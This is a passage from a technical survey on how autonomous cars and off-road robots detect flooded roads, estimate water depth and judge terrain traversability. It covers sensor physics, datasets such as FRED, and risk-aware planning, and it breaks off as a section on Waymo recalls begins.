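| Camera | Even grey texture | Darker road with glare | Reflected sky; close up, perhaps the road beneath | Reflected sky; close up, the colour of the water |
| Polarization camera | Weak polarization | Moderate polarization | Strong polarization | Same as a puddle |
| Lidar | Steady echoes | Weaker echoes, some missing | Few echoes or none | Same as a puddle |
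| Radar | Weak echo | Weaker echo | Almost no echo | Same as a puddle |

### What reaches each sensor

Dry asphalt is rough, so it scatters light in all directions and looks much the same from any angle. Once water covers the stones, the surface acts as a mirror. In *3D tracking of water hazards with polarized stereo cameras*, Nguyen, Milford and Mahony (2017) model the light from a puddle as having four parts: the mirror reflection, light scattered by the roughness of the surface, light scattered back by particles in the water, and light from the bottom. Only the light from the particles and the bottom can indicate depth. In clear, shallow water, lane markings may show through. Muddy water can hide the bottom within a few centimetres, and any further depth hardly changes the image.

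The strength of the mirror reflection depends on the viewing angle, and therefore on distance. For calm water and a camera 1.77 metres above the road, the height Nguyen and colleagues used, the standard reflection equations give these figures:

| Distance to the water | Horizontally polarized light reflected | Vertically polarized light reflected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 11% | 0.4% | 6% |
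| 10 m | 46% | 24% | 35% |
| 30 m | 77% | 62% | 69% |
| 50 m | 85% | 75% | 80% |

The equations for reflection from water include the viewing angle and the refractive index of water, but not the depth. Light from the bottom has to pass through the same surface to reach the camera, and only the share that the surface doesn't reflect gets through, which is 94% at 3 metres and 20% at 50 metres. The sky is also usually much brighter than a muddy road bed. A car needs about 53 metres to stop comfortably from 40 mph, and at that distance its camera receives mostly reflected sky.

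A polarization camera measures how strongly the light at each pixel vibrates in one direction rather than another. Water reflects horizontally polarized light more strongly than vertically polarized, while dry asphalt scatters the two about equally. In the table, the gap between them is 22 percentage points at 10 metres and 10 points at 50 metres. Strong horizontal polarization is a good sign of water, but it is the same over a puddle and a flood.

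Skylight can distort the signal because it is already partly polarized when it reaches the water. Nguyen and colleagues calculated that if the incoming light is 80% polarized in the vertical plane, the vertical part of the reflection is stronger than the horizontal part, the reverse of the usual pattern. At some intermediate polarization, the two parts must be equally strong, leaving no difference to measure.

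Lidar depends on part of each pulse scattering back to the car, but a wet road reflects much of the pulse forward. According to *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022), the echo weakens as the water gets deeper, and wet roads were the main cause of missing road points in the driving data it analysed. *Robo3D* (2023) simulates the effect by deleting every ground point whose echo would be too weak to distinguish from the sensor's noise. A weak echo may therefore carry some information about a thin film of water, but a puddle and a flood can leave the same gap in the data.

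A smooth wet road can also act as a mirror and make a sensor record points in the wrong place. *All Weather Perception* (2016) describes pulses that bounced off such a road on their way to or from another object. Because these pulses had travelled farther, the software estimated the ground to be lower than it was. A harmless wet road could then look like a dip.

Car radar typically works at 77 GHz, where the wavelength is about 4 mm. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Ghost Images in Automotive Radar* (2020) explains that such long waves work well in rain, snow and fog, but that many everyday objects reflect them like mirrors. *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (2021) states that any surface smooth relative to the wavelength gives a mirror reflection. Calm water is easily smooth enough, so it reflects most of the signal away from the car. Water also absorbs these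 waves within about a millimetre, so no echo returns from the bottom.

### Early water detectors

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) began building water detectors for driverless off-road vehicles in the early 2000s. *Daytime Water Detection by Fusing Multiple Cues for Autonomous Off-Road Navigation* (Rankin, Matthies and Huertas, 2004) describes a detector that uses a set of rules to combine cues from colour, texture and reflections in stereo range data. Stereo cameras estimate distance by comparing two views, and they place the reflection of a tree below the ground.

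JPL later built separate detectors for near and far water because the reflected sky is a strong cue far away, but the water's own colour takes over close up (Rankin and Matthies, 2010, *Daytime water detection based on color variation*). The long-range detector, described in NASA's *Water Detection Based on Sky Reflections*, looked for sky colours below the horizon and worked at roughly 20 to 100 metres. The close-range detector, described in SAE's *Water Detection Based on Color Variation* (2012), worked up to 30 metres away. It relied on colour changing more, and more evenly, across water than across soil or plants. Both were for water in the open. On a city street, water may reflect a bridge, a wall or parked cars instead of the sky.

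Nguyen and colleagues tested polarization on real drives, using a car-mounted stereo camera with a horizontal polarizing film over the left lens and a vertical one over the right. They recorded 1,360 metres of country road and 780 metres in a car park. On the road, their detector found 86% of the water pixels, but only 38% of the pixels it marked as water were correct. Without a correction for the angle to the sky, only 25% were correct. The correction made no difference in the car park, where trees blocked much of the sky.

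Wet ground, which also reflects and polarizes light, caused many of the false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues point out that detecting wet ground is useful in itself, but a car deciding whether to stop needs to distinguish a wet lane from a flooded one. The detector found about 90% of the water between 3 and 10 metres away and about 20% at around 35 metres. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that future work could estimate depth from how the water's colour changes with the viewing angle.

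The hardware has become simpler since then. *Pola4All* (2023), a survey of the field, describes sensors that capture colour and polarization in a single snapshot. These sensors still add cost and calibration work, so *PolarVis* (2026) trains a network on 10,000 matched sets of images to predict the polarization image from an ordinary colour image. The predicted image may help other software use what is already in the colour image, but it can't restore a difference that the colour camera never recorded.

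In *Single Image Water Hazard Detection using FCN with Reflection Attention Units*, Han, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) introduced a network with units that match the water surface with the sky and scenery it reflects. They also released Puddle-1000, a set of 985 road images with the water marked, which became one of the main benchmarks. In *AGSENet*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) corrected significant mislabelling in Puddle-1000, filled in missing labels, and added sets of foggy and night-time images. Their new network beat earlier ones by 0.6 to 2 percentage points. Puddle-1000 later became unavailable when the storage service that hosted it closed.

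### FRED, a dataset of flooded roads

In May 2026, researchers at Queensland University of Technology released a larger replacement, the Flooded Road Environments Dataset (*FRED*), with about 5,340 samples from five sites near Brisbane, Australia (Malone, Demmel and Glaser, 2026). They believe it is the first driving dataset with several types of sensor that specifically targets water hazards on roads.

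The research team used a Renault Zoe with front and rear cameras, a 64-beam lidar and satellite positioning accurate to a few centimetres. A person drove it as close to the water as was safe. Mount Cotton had puddles, Pullenvale had a running stream, and Cambogan, Dairy Creek and Holmview had serious flooding. The team returned months later to record dry runs at every site except Mount Cotton.

The labels divide each front-camera image from the flooded runs into water, road and everything else, but don't give the water's depth. There are no separate lidar labels, partly because the lidar often got no echo from most of the water. The software kit includes an experimental tool that fills these gaps with points on the plane of the road. Such points can be useful for research, but if a car's planner received only the filled-in version, its data would show an intact road without the gap that was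 a sign of possible water, which is model-level aliasing.

Malone and colleagues scored five existing or adapted detectors by their overlap with the labelled water:

| Detector | Mount Cotton | Cambogan | Dairy Creek | Holmview | Pullenvale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLab V3 with reflection units | 86.88 | 31.06 | 6.93 | 18.82 | 17.99 |
| GA-Nav, trained on RUGD | 21.78 | 13.59 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 20.83 |
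| GA-Nav, trained on RELLIS-3D | 23.0 | 0.56 | 5.75 | 2.75 | 7.62 |
| V-Flood | 30.31 | 19.37 | 43.42 | 19.77 | 19.53 |
| YOLOv8 | 19.22 | 12.35 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 24.88 |

DeepLab V3 is a general image segmentation network, and the team added the 2018 reflection units to it. GA-Nav classifies off-road terrain, and RUGD and RELLIS-3D are off-road datasets. V-Flood measures urban floods from video. The YOLOv8 model was trained on a separate set of water images.

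The overlap score, or intersection over union, is the area that both the detector and the label mark as water, divided by the area that either marks. A perfect match scores 100. A detector that marks half the water and nothing else scores 50. So does one that marks all the water plus an equal area of dry road, although missing half the flood could be far more dangerous. If an image contains no water, the score is 100 when the detector marks nothing and 0 when it marks even one pixel. A detector that never marked anything would therefore average a score equal to the percentage of images without water, so some of the low scores in the table may be even less impressive than they look.

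The reflection network scored 86.88 on Mount Cotton, the sequence it was trained on, but between 6.93 and 31.06 on the other four sites. Mount Cotton has puddles while three of the other sites have large floods, so the drop reflects a change in both the place and the kind of water. V-Flood, which was not trained on any FRED images, outscored the reflection network on three of the four other sites. The one- or two-point gains on the older puddle datasets are small compared with these drops, so they are weak evidence of how well a detector will do on an unfamiliar road.

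All the methods performed worse at a distance. At Cambogan, the reflection network marked the flood fairly well from close up but missed most of it from a moderate distance, where a car would still have had room to stop. The methods also raised false alarms on dry road, often where the surface was in shadow or uneven. Malone and colleagues warn that such errors could cause phantom braking, in which a car brakes when there is no hazard.

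People labelled the water from the same camera images that the networks received, so those images must have contained much of the evidence that the networks missed. This suggests model-level aliasing. The argument is weaker for distant water because the labelling tool carried outlines from one frame to another, so a labeller could have recognized a faint patch in one frame after seeing it clearly in another.

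### Depth from wheels, people and signs

People usually estimate water depth from a photograph by looking for something of known size standing in the water. *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (Fuad and Qian, 2026) gives the height of a sedan's tyre as about 63 cm and a bus's as about 94 cm. Water halfway up the tyre is therefore about 31 cm deep beside the sedan and 47 cm deep beside the bus, so software that mistakes one vehicle for the other will get the depth wrong.

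Much of the recent work uses vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and return a written answer. In *Automated Floodwater Depth Estimation Using Large Multimodal Model for Rapid Flood Mapping* (2024), GPT-4 Vision identified the water level as a person's mid-thigh and estimated a depth of 0.6 metres. *Knowledge-Guided Vision-Language Inference for Image-Based Urban Flood Depth Estimation* (2025) presents FloodVision, which looks up the heights of parts of people and vehicles and averages the resulting depth estimates. Fuad and Qian's review of earlier work gives average errors of 25 cm for GPT-4 Vision, about 12 cm for a method that uses stop signs, and 8.17 cm for FloodVision.

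Fuad and Qian report an average error of 0.40 cm for their model, FloodLlama. They trained and tested it on street scenes from a game engine, with water 0 to 40 cm deep and each image labelled with the exact depth. The training prompts also supplied the vehicle's tyre height and ground clearance, which a car would have to work out on a real street. In the deepest and most dangerous water, between 31 and 40 cm, the average error rose to 0.97 cm, and underestimates outnumbered overestimates by about 12%. Water that deep covers the wheel arches, which the model uses to judge depth.

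In an August follow-up, *Mechanistic Interpretability-Guided Selective Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models...*, Fuad, Qian and Zhu (2026) tested the approach on 300 real flood photographs. They report 98.62% accuracy for their best version, but it only had to choose between no flood, less than 30 cm and more than 30 cm. The photographs were not labelled with depths in centimetres, so the 0.40 cm figure applies only to simulated water. The set also had too few night scenes, deep floods and scenes without vehicles.

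The model's accuracy also depended on the wording of the prompt. One version correctly classified 98% of the deepest floods when asked to reason step by step, but only 83% with a simple prompt. The errors tended to put deep water in the shallower class, so a small change in wording could produce a dangerous mistake from the same photograph.

Fuad and colleagues also tested where the model represents water depth by using a linear formula to predict it from the internal activity at eight of the layers where image and text information meet. Before flood training, the formula did worse than guessing the average depth at all eight layers. After training, it worked from layer 23 onward, with an error of about 5 cm. A linear formula can miss information that is present in a more complicated form, so the test doesn't prove that the untrained model lacked information about depth. But it is a practical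 way to look for where a model's internal activity loses or gains a distinction.

In the November paper *Knowledge-Guided Floodwater Level Reasoning for Cloud-Edge Collaborative Monitoring*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort floods into four levels: no floodwater, under 15 cm, 15 to 30 cm, and over 30 cm. They rewarded their model, HydroReasoner, for picking a suitable reference object and reasoning from the waterline to a depth. Its accuracy was 92.0% on images similar to its training data and 87.6% on street-camera images from Tianjin. Without special training, GPT-5 scored 75.9% on the Tianjin images, Gemini 3 81.0% and Grok 4 82.0%. Newer versions of GPT and Gemini have since come out.

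Most of HydroReasoner's errors were confusions between the two deepest levels, which the human labellers also disagreed about most often. It assigned 99% of the Tianjin floods that were deeper than 15 cm to one of those two levels. That is good enough for many flood alerts, though less helpful to a vehicle that can cross 25 cm of water but not 40 cm.

These methods work best when the image shows an object to measure the water against. Zhou and colleagues included some scenes without one, where the model has to use cues such as ripples and muddiness. Those cues are weaker, because calm brown water can be any depth. If a flooded underpass contains no reference object, its depth may be impossible to judge from a single image.

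### Depth from a stored map

A car can also estimate the water's depth using a map of the road's height made when the road was dry. It finds the edge of the water, looks up the height of the ground there, and subtracts the height of the road under the water. This method assumes that the water's surface is level.

Suppose the water meets the road where the map gives a height of 12.40 metres, and the lowest point of the road ahead is at 11.95 metres. The greatest depth is

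12.40 − 11.95 = 0.45 m.

A car that can safely cross 0.35 metres of water should stop if the water is 0.45 metres deep. If the map puts the road's lowest point 0.15 metres too high, at 12.10 metres instead of 11.95, the car estimates a depth of 0.30 metres and drives into water 0.10 metres over its limit. If the map puts that point 0.15 metres too low, the estimate is 0.60 metres and the car still stops. However, the same error would make it stop unnecessarily for water 0.25 metres deep, because it would estimate the depth as 0.40 metres.

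If the whole map is 0.15 metres too high, the waterline and the low point shift by the same amount, so the estimated depth stays at 0.45 metres. Errors in the map's height affect the estimate only when they differ from one part of the road to another. The estimate also depends on locating the water's edge accurately. On a road with a 2% slope, misplacing the waterline by 5 metres changes the estimated depth by 0.1 metres, and the FRED results show that current detectors outline distant water poorly.

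In the earlier flood example, the car could drive on only if the chance of deep water was below about 1 in 1,000. Suppose the map method's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15 metres. If the car had no other evidence, even an estimate of zero depth would leave a 1% chance that the water was deeper than 0.35 metres. The standard deviation would have to be about 0.08 metres or less to justify crossing water with an estimated depth of 0.10 metres.

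Published errors are much larger, although they come from methods for surveying disasters from above. Leo, Karimi and Rahnemoonfar (2026), in *Geometric Flood Depth Estimation*, combined aerial images of Hurricane Harvey with elevation maps. Their typical error was about 2 metres compared with depths from FEMA, the US disaster agency. They used a height near the top of the range along the waterline rather than the average. They avoided the very highest points because these may be trees or walls that the software mistook for water. *ALTIS* (2026) cites an error of 0.31 metres for an earlier study that used detailed lidar maps. The global elevation map used in *ALTIS* has errors of about 4 metres in built-up or wooded areas.

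A fleet that surveyed its own streets with lidar could probably do much better. Researchers could try this at four sites using FRED's dry runs, but they could not check the results without measured depths. The car also has to locate itself on the map, which flooding can make harder. Malone and colleagues tested eight programs that recognize a place from a camera image. All eight were right every time on the dry runs, but only 61% to 90% of the time at flooded Cambogan. Accurate satellite positioning would avoid much of this problem where the signal is good.

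Another option is to measure the height of the water directly. *HydroMap* (2026) uses stereo cameras to do this for boats, because lidar often gets few or no echoes from water. In tests on canals, its typical error was below 5 cm. A car could subtract the mapped road height from the water height to get the depth, without having to find the water's edge. But if the map was 0.15 metres too high throughout, the calculated depth would be 0.15 metres too small, because the error would no longer cancel out.

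Flowing water slopes downstream, so the assumption of a level surface fails. It can also wash away the road bed. If it has removed 0.60 metres at the lowest point, the real depth is 1.05 metres, but the map method still gives 0.45. This mistake could be fatal in a shallower flood. With the waterline at 12.15 metres, the method gives a depth of 0.20 metres, well within the car's limit, when the real depth is 0.80.

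If the water is muddy, the camera, lidar and radar readings may be the same whether the road beneath is still there or not, which makes this sensor-level aliasing. A more accurate map won't help if it shows a road that no longer exists, and neither will a better detector for the water's edge, since the edge hasn't moved. A vehicle that has just driven through provides better evidence. The waterline on its wheels indicates the depth, and its safe crossing shows that the road could still carry a vehicle of that weight, at least along its path.

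## Off-road vehicles and ground that looks passable

Off the road, too, the best evidence that ground is passable is often that a vehicle has already crossed it. Many recent off-road systems learn from recordings of earlier drives to predict *traversability*, which is whether a given vehicle can safely cross a given piece of ground. The prediction usually becomes a cost map, a top-down grid in which each cell holds a number for how risky or rough the ground is. The planner then looks for a route with a low total cost.

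### Four look-alike pairs

An off-road vehicle judges ground by its shape, mostly from lidar, and by its appearance, from cameras. Each of these pairs defeats at least one of the two:

| Pair | What shape shows | What appearance shows |
|---|---|---|
| Soft grass / grass hiding a rock | The top of the grass in both cases | Grass in both cases |
| Firm soil / mud | Flat ground in both cases | Perhaps a darker, shinier surface over mud, but not how soft or deep it is |
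| Leaf litter / leaf-covered rocks | A bump, if the rock is big enough | Leaves in both cases |
| Shadow / ditch | Ordinary ground under a shadow, missing data at a ditch | A dark patch in both cases |

Tall grass is a hard case because it can hide obstacles from lidar. In *Mapless, Stabilizing, and Anti-Stuck Flipper Control for Articulated Tracked Robots* (Číhala, Sarga and colleagues, 2026), a tracked robot was sent over a log in tall grass. The grass blocked the lidar pulses, so the log did not appear on the robot's map. The log had left a gap in the grass, and a map-based controller treated the gap as a drop. The controller lowered the front flippers, which are movable tracks for climbing, and they slid under the log and trapped the robot. A mapless controller, which used only the robot's tilt, its flipper angles and whether it was moving, got the robot across.

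This is sensor-level aliasing. Cameras also detect only the grass, and Číhala and colleagues consider foliage-penetrating radar too bulky and coarse to be practical. The mapless controller in effect found the log by touching it, which is fine for a slow robot, but a truck can't safely find a ditch that way.

A shadow doesn't affect lidar, because lidar supplies its own light, so it can help separate a shadow from a ditch. The trouble is distance. A lidar at height h looks over the near edge of a ditch of width w, at distance d, and sees the far wall only down to a depth of

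h × w / d.

From 20 metres away, a lidar mounted 1.8 metres up can see only the top 9 cm of the far wall of a ditch 1 metre wide. From 5 metres, it can see the top 36 cm. At 20 metres, a ditch 2 metres deep therefore gives the same reading as a rut of the same width that is 10 cm deep. *An Open-Source LiDAR and Monocular Off-Road Autonomous Navigation Stack* (2026) leaves ditches and holes to future work because of this missing information.

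Missing lidar data can also mean a blind spot. In *Large-Scale Tunnel Air-Ground Collaboration With FLISP* (2026), a ground vehicle's lidar had a blind spot directly ahead. The planner treated the empty patch as free space and straightened its path through it, which in a curved tunnel steered the vehicle toward the outer wall and a possible rollover. In *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026), a system made the opposite error and became too cautious when something blocked its lidar completely. Software should store an empty cell as "unknown". Storing it as "free" discards that information, which is model-level aliasing.

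### Why shape blocks grass and appearance accepts a log

A shape-based method calculates the slope of each cell and the step in height between neighbouring cells. Grass 60 cm tall reflects lidar pulses from up to 60 cm above the soil, so the method treats it much like a block of that height. In its hardest simulated environment, the open-source navigation stack could not distinguish high grass from trees or rocks, which made its routes worse. This error can hide real obstacles even though it seems safe, because if a whole meadow is marked as an obstacle, a rock in it can't be distinguished from the grass.

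An appearance-based method sorts the ground into classes, such as grass or gravel, or learns which colours and textures went with easy driving. The classes can be too broad. *STONE Dataset* (2026) shows a scene in which low plants and a dense bush are both "vegetation", although a robot can drive over the plants but not the bush. A log is brown and rough, like much of a forest floor. If no training drive hit a log, nothing in the data connects that appearance with harm, and the method may rate the log as easy to drive over.

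Using both shape and appearance helps when one can make up for the other. Shape can reveal a rock under leaves, and appearance can show that a tall object is only grass. But when grass completely covers a rock, both are misleading.

### How a robot labels its own training data

Marking passable ground by hand in thousands of images is slow, and people may not know what a particular robot can cross. In self-supervised learning, software produces the labels from the robot's own experience:

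1. **Driving.** A person drives the robot over ground that they expect it to manage.
2. **Recording.** The robot stores its camera images and lidar scans, along with its movements, vibration and sometimes motor current.
3. **Labelling.** Software works out where the wheels went and marks those places in images taken a few seconds earlier, when the ground was still ahead. What happened later becomes the label for what the camera saw before.
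4. **Generalizing.** A neural network learns to predict the label from the images or scans, then applies what it has learned to ground that no robot has driven on.

A label can simply mark ground as passable, or it can grade it. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (Jia, Li and How, 2025) grades bumpiness by measuring the robot's vertical acceleration over a tenth of a second and dividing by its speed, because the same ground shakes a faster robot harder. *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* (Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) starts with five minutes of driving on one smooth surface, then scores other ground by how closely the motor and motion readings resemble those from that drive.

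### The missing half of each pair

*Scene-Agnostic Traversability Labeling and Estimation via a Multimodal Self-supervised Framework* (2025) points out that safety makes it impossible to collect negative samples, or examples of impassable ground, by driving a robot into obstacles. Driving recordings therefore contain plenty of soft grass but almost no grass with a rock in it.

Suppose a driver crosses 1,000 patches of tall grass and never hits a rock. If more than 0.3% of such patches hid a rock, the chance of hitting none would be less than 5%. But this applies only to the kind of grass the driver chose to cross. The driver may have known where the rocks were, or seen one from another angle, and the patches they avoided could be far more dangerous.

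Treating all undriven ground as impassable would be wrong too, since most of it may be fine. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) uses positive-unlabelled learning, which treats driven ground as passable and everything else as unknown. The standard version estimates the network's error on impassable ground indirectly:

share impassable × error on impassable ground = error on all ground − share passable × error on driven ground.

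Each "error" here is the penalty the network would receive if all the ground in question were impassable. The equation holds only if driven ground is a representative sample of passable ground, but drivers prefer easy ground. The equation also can't distinguish between two states that look identical. The system gets its explicit hazard signals from lidar instead.

*Self-Supervised Traversability Learning with Online Prototype Adaptation for Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (Bu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also uses obstacles detected by lidar as examples of impassable ground. It compares its method with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images of ground that a vehicle has driven over. An autoencoder treats ground as dangerous if it rebuilds the image badly, but a capable one may also rebuild dangerous ground well and so treat it as safe. On the off-road dataset RELLIS-3D,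 the autoencoder marked 81% of impassable ground as passable, against 19% for the new method. (In these papers, such an error is a "false positive" because "passable" is the positive class. For a hazard detector it would be a false negative.) The lidar labels help with hazards that stick up, but not with a rock that lidar can't detect.

*SyNeT* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing examples of impassable ground by using an image generator to add rocks, logs and tree stumps to off-road scenes. The network learns that these objects are impassable. With such objects in 20% of the training images, the share of impassable ground marked passable on RELLIS-3D fell from 10.0% to 8.7% for one existing method and from 9.7% to 8.3% for another. On test images that also contained generated obstacles, the share fell from 11.7% to 10.3% for the first method and from 13.3% to 9.7% for the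 second.

The painted objects are visible, however. Painting a rock and then covering it with grass would add a picture of grass labelled "impassable" to thousands of similar pictures labelled "passable". The network could learn how often grass hides a rock only if the painted rocks were as common as real ones.

Both Bu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues count all mud in RELLIS-3D as passable. Their scoring doesn't penalize a network for classifying mud that would trap a vehicle as passable, so these results don't measure whether the network can distinguish firm soil from mud.

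### A label belongs to the vehicle that earned it

*Verti-Arena* (2025), which describes an indoor test site for off-road robots, notes that whether something is an obstacle depends on the vehicle's capabilities. Hindel and colleagues recorded forest ground with a wheeled robot, the Husky, and a legged one, Spot. The Husky rolled over low branches with little effort, but Spot's legs got stuck in them. The learned traversability scores were medium for the Husky and low for Spot, so the Husky took a shortcut through sparse forest and Spot went around on gravel. The system in *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* also makes traversability depend on speed, and in simulation its vehicle accelerated to jump across ditches.

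Sharing data between vehicles can therefore make a correct label dangerous. *FLINT* (Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that labels brush as passable because it can crush it. The label stays the same when a smaller robot that can't crush brush learns from it.

*FLINT* also asks how much ground a successful drive should label. Earlier projects disagreed. One marked only the points where a robot's feet had safely touched the ground, another a stretch driven without a collision, and a third anything that looked like ground already crossed. Bonilla and colleagues compared three answers, using the same recordings and the same pretrained vision network:

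- **Wheel track.** Only the strip that the wheels cover in the next two seconds is passable. The software picks examples of impassable ground from outside a margin around it.
- **Whole surface.** A program called SAM3 divides the image into surfaces and objects. If the wheel track overlaps at least 5% of one, all of it is passable. Only the sky counts as impassable, and everything else stays unlabelled.
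- **Similar patches.** A program called STEGO groups patches that look alike, and the groups that the wheel track overlaps are passable.

A fourth version learned from human labels. All four then drove a Husky on the same route on the same day, with the same planner:

| Labels | Distance | Share driven autonomously | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole surface | 1,126 m | 99.0% | 3 |
| Similar patches | 1,060 m | 97.7% | 3 |
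| Human | 1,115 m | 96.3% | 7 |
| Wheel track | 1,165 m | 87.5% | 8 |

The human-labelled version had done best on RELLIS-3D but needed more interventions in the field than two of the self-supervised versions. This is weak evidence because each version drove the route only once. If two versions were equally good and needed ten interventions between them, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 would happen about a third of the time. The counts also combine interventions caused by misjudged ground with those caused by tight turns that the planner couldn't handle.

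*FLINT* credits labels collected by the robot itself, but its training recordings came from an all-terrain vehicle, not the Husky. The trial is therefore better evidence that labels can transfer between vehicles on an easy route of forest and gravel. Bonilla and colleagues blame the wheel track's poor results on labels that never spread beyond the strip. It probably also did poorly because it counted a lot of passable ground as impassable.

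Spreading the label makes the hidden-rock problem worse. If the wheels touch 5% of a patch of tall grass, the whole-surface method marks the entire patch as passable, including any part the driver avoided because of a rock.

### Trials with rocks, logs and trees

Jia and colleagues built a system called TRAIL that combines shape and appearance. Its implicit neural representation is a network that takes the coordinates of any point nearby and returns the predicted height and bumpiness there, instead of filling in a fixed grid. Because the output changes smoothly from point to point, the planner can calculate which way to shift a path to make it less bumpy. It also slows the robot on rough ground. Before other limits apply, the preferred speed v minimizes

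(time weight) / v + (bump weight) × b³ × v,

where b is the predicted bumpiness and 3 is one of the exponents they tried. Doubling b cuts the preferred speed to about 35% of what it was.

TRAIL was compared with two other complete systems. One, Geometry, uses slope, steps and curvature. The other, WayFASTER, learns to predict traction, the ratio of the robot's actual speed to its commanded speed. The tests with hidden rocks and logs were simulated, with three runs per system on each path. In a meadow, Geometry drove straight over a rock in tall grass and WayFASTER clipped it. The average peak vertical acceleration was 76 m/s² for Geometry, 43 for WayFASTER and 4 for TRAIL.

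The next tests used eight simulated forest paths where leaves covered most of the rocks. TRAIL finished 23 of 24 runs, Geometry 15 and WayFASTER 9. On the path with a log, WayFASTER treated the log as passable and Geometry treated the grass and bushes around it as impassable, so both failed all three runs. TRAIL finished two of the three and failed the other when a wheel hit a tree trunk and the robot lost track of its position. On the two paths with a trap of leaf-covered rocks, TRAIL finished all six runs, Geometry two and WayFASTER none.

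TRAIL avoided these rocks using the simulated camera and lidar, so the sensor readings must have contained some sign of them. The other systems' failures therefore look like model-level aliasing, unlike the case of the real log in tall grass. Part of TRAIL's advantage came from its planner. When Jia and colleagues gave TRAIL's terrain predictions to several versions of a common short-range planner, the versions that reached the goal in the meadow had peak accelerations of 21 to 87 m/s².

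The field trials used a small wheeled robot, with goals about 9 metres away and three trials per system in each of five places:

| Place | TRAIL | Geometry | WayFASTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: tree trunks and roots | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| II: tall vegetation | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| III: both | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| IV: tree trunks and roots | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| V: both | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Successes out of 15 | 13 | 4 | 1 |

The geometry-based method failed wherever vegetation was tall but passable. WayFASTER failed wherever there were solid obstacles, and two of its three trials in the tall vegetation ended in a collision with a thin tree. Its training data contained no deliberate collisions with trees, which fits the problem of one-sided labels. None of the five test sites had a rock or log completely hidden from view.

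On a longer run of about 370 metres, TRAIL needed eight interventions. In two, the sensors missed small trees that were outside the camera's view and in lidar blind spots. One was a decision fault, in which the planner smoothed out two tight turns between trees. The other five happened on wet ground where the tyres couldn't grip. Jia and colleagues call this a hardware limit, but the robot also drove onto ground it couldn't cross. They suggest adding wet conditions to the training data.

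### Planning on the worst cases

A network can predict a range of possible costs for a piece of ground, with a probability for each, instead of a single cost. The planner can then use the average of the worst cases, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). At a setting of 0.8, CVaR is the average of the worst 20% of outcomes, and at 0 it is the ordinary average.

Suppose a gravel path will cost 8 or 12 with equal probability. A path through bushes has a 95% chance of costing 5 and a 5% chance of costing 105. Both average 10, so a planner that uses averages has no reason to prefer either. The worst 20% of outcomes on the gravel path all cost 12. For the bushes, they consist of the 5% that cost 105 and another 15% that cost 5:

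(0.05 × 105 + 0.15 × 5) / 0.20 = 30.

The planner now chooses the gravel.

*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) used this method on a full-size all-terrain vehicle, training a network on about four hours of expert driving. Training raised the penalty for places where the planner's route went but the expert didn't, so the expert's detours gave some evidence of danger. The network also learned to fill in ground that the vehicle couldn't yet see, using later scans of the same place as the correct answer.

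They tested four versions on a snowy course of about 1.4 km, apparently with one run each:

| Version | Interventions | Of which collisions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filling-in | 4 | 1 | 4.33 m/s |
| Hand-designed costs, with filling-in | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s |
| Learned costs, with filling-in | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
| Learned costs, with filling-in and CVaR | 1 | 0 | 4.49 m/s |

*TravSUITE* reports 80% fewer navigation errors. This figure seems to come from adding collisions to interventions in the first and last rows of its table, which gives a fall from five to one. But the interventions already include the collisions, so the drop is from four to one, or 75%. The two rows also differ in both the filling-in and the use of CVaR. Adding CVaR alone cut interventions from two to one and lowered the average speed by 6%. With numbers this small, another run could easily change the ranking.

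The result at a group of traffic cones is more informative. The training data contained no cones, and the version with learned costs but no CVaR planned a path straight through them. With CVaR, the vehicle drove around them. The network's predictions for the cones were uncertain, and CVaR turned that uncertainty into a higher cost.

The system also adjusts its CVaR setting, which controls how cautious it is, raising it to as much as 0.8 when the vehicle is moving fast and lowering it when progress is slow. On the snowy course, the setting fell to between 0.2 and 0.5 in some areas of denser vegetation. Lowering the setting keeps the vehicle from getting stuck, but it makes the planner less cautious where plants could hide an obstacle.

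Planning on the worst cases can also fail when all the ground looks equally risky. The Geometry system in the TRAIL trials already used CVaR, but its risk map of the simulated meadow was almost uniform. With a low weight on risk, it drove over the rock, and with a high weight, it wavered and didn't reach the goal.

A confident mistake is more dangerous. Suppose a third path crosses tall grass that hides a rock, and the network has learned only from safe crossings. It might predict a 99.9% chance of a cost of 5 and a 0.1% chance of 105. The average is 5.1 and the CVaR at 0.8 is 5.5, so the planner prefers the grass to both other paths by either measure. Penalizing poorly observed ground wouldn't help either. In *Occlusion-Aware, Quasi-Static, Stability-Oriented Trajectory Planning on Uneven Terrain* (2026), a planner with such a penalty steered a robot away from ground hidden behind a tree,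 but a meadow in full view returns plenty of lidar points, all from the grass.

Triest and colleagues call their own uncertainty estimate rudimentary and expect a more principled one to do better on unfamiliar ground. To account for hidden rocks, the planner also needs an estimate of how often grass like this conceals one. Surveying the same meadow after mowing could provide that figure. If it were 2%, the grass path's average cost would be 7, still lower than the gravel's 10, but its CVaR would be 15, against 12 for the gravel, so the planner would take the gravel path.

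## Stopped school buses and closed freeway lanes

The lane beside a stopped school bus may be empty, dry and level, and so may a freeway lane that a road crew has closed. Both are dangerous because children or workers may step into the lane, expecting traffic to keep out. A good enough sensor could in principle find a physical hazard such as a hidden rock or a metre of water, but here the only warning may be a flashing light, a sign or a row of cones. Waymo recalled its robotaxis in December 2025 over stopped school buses and in June 2026 over freeway construction zones.

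### Recall 25E084

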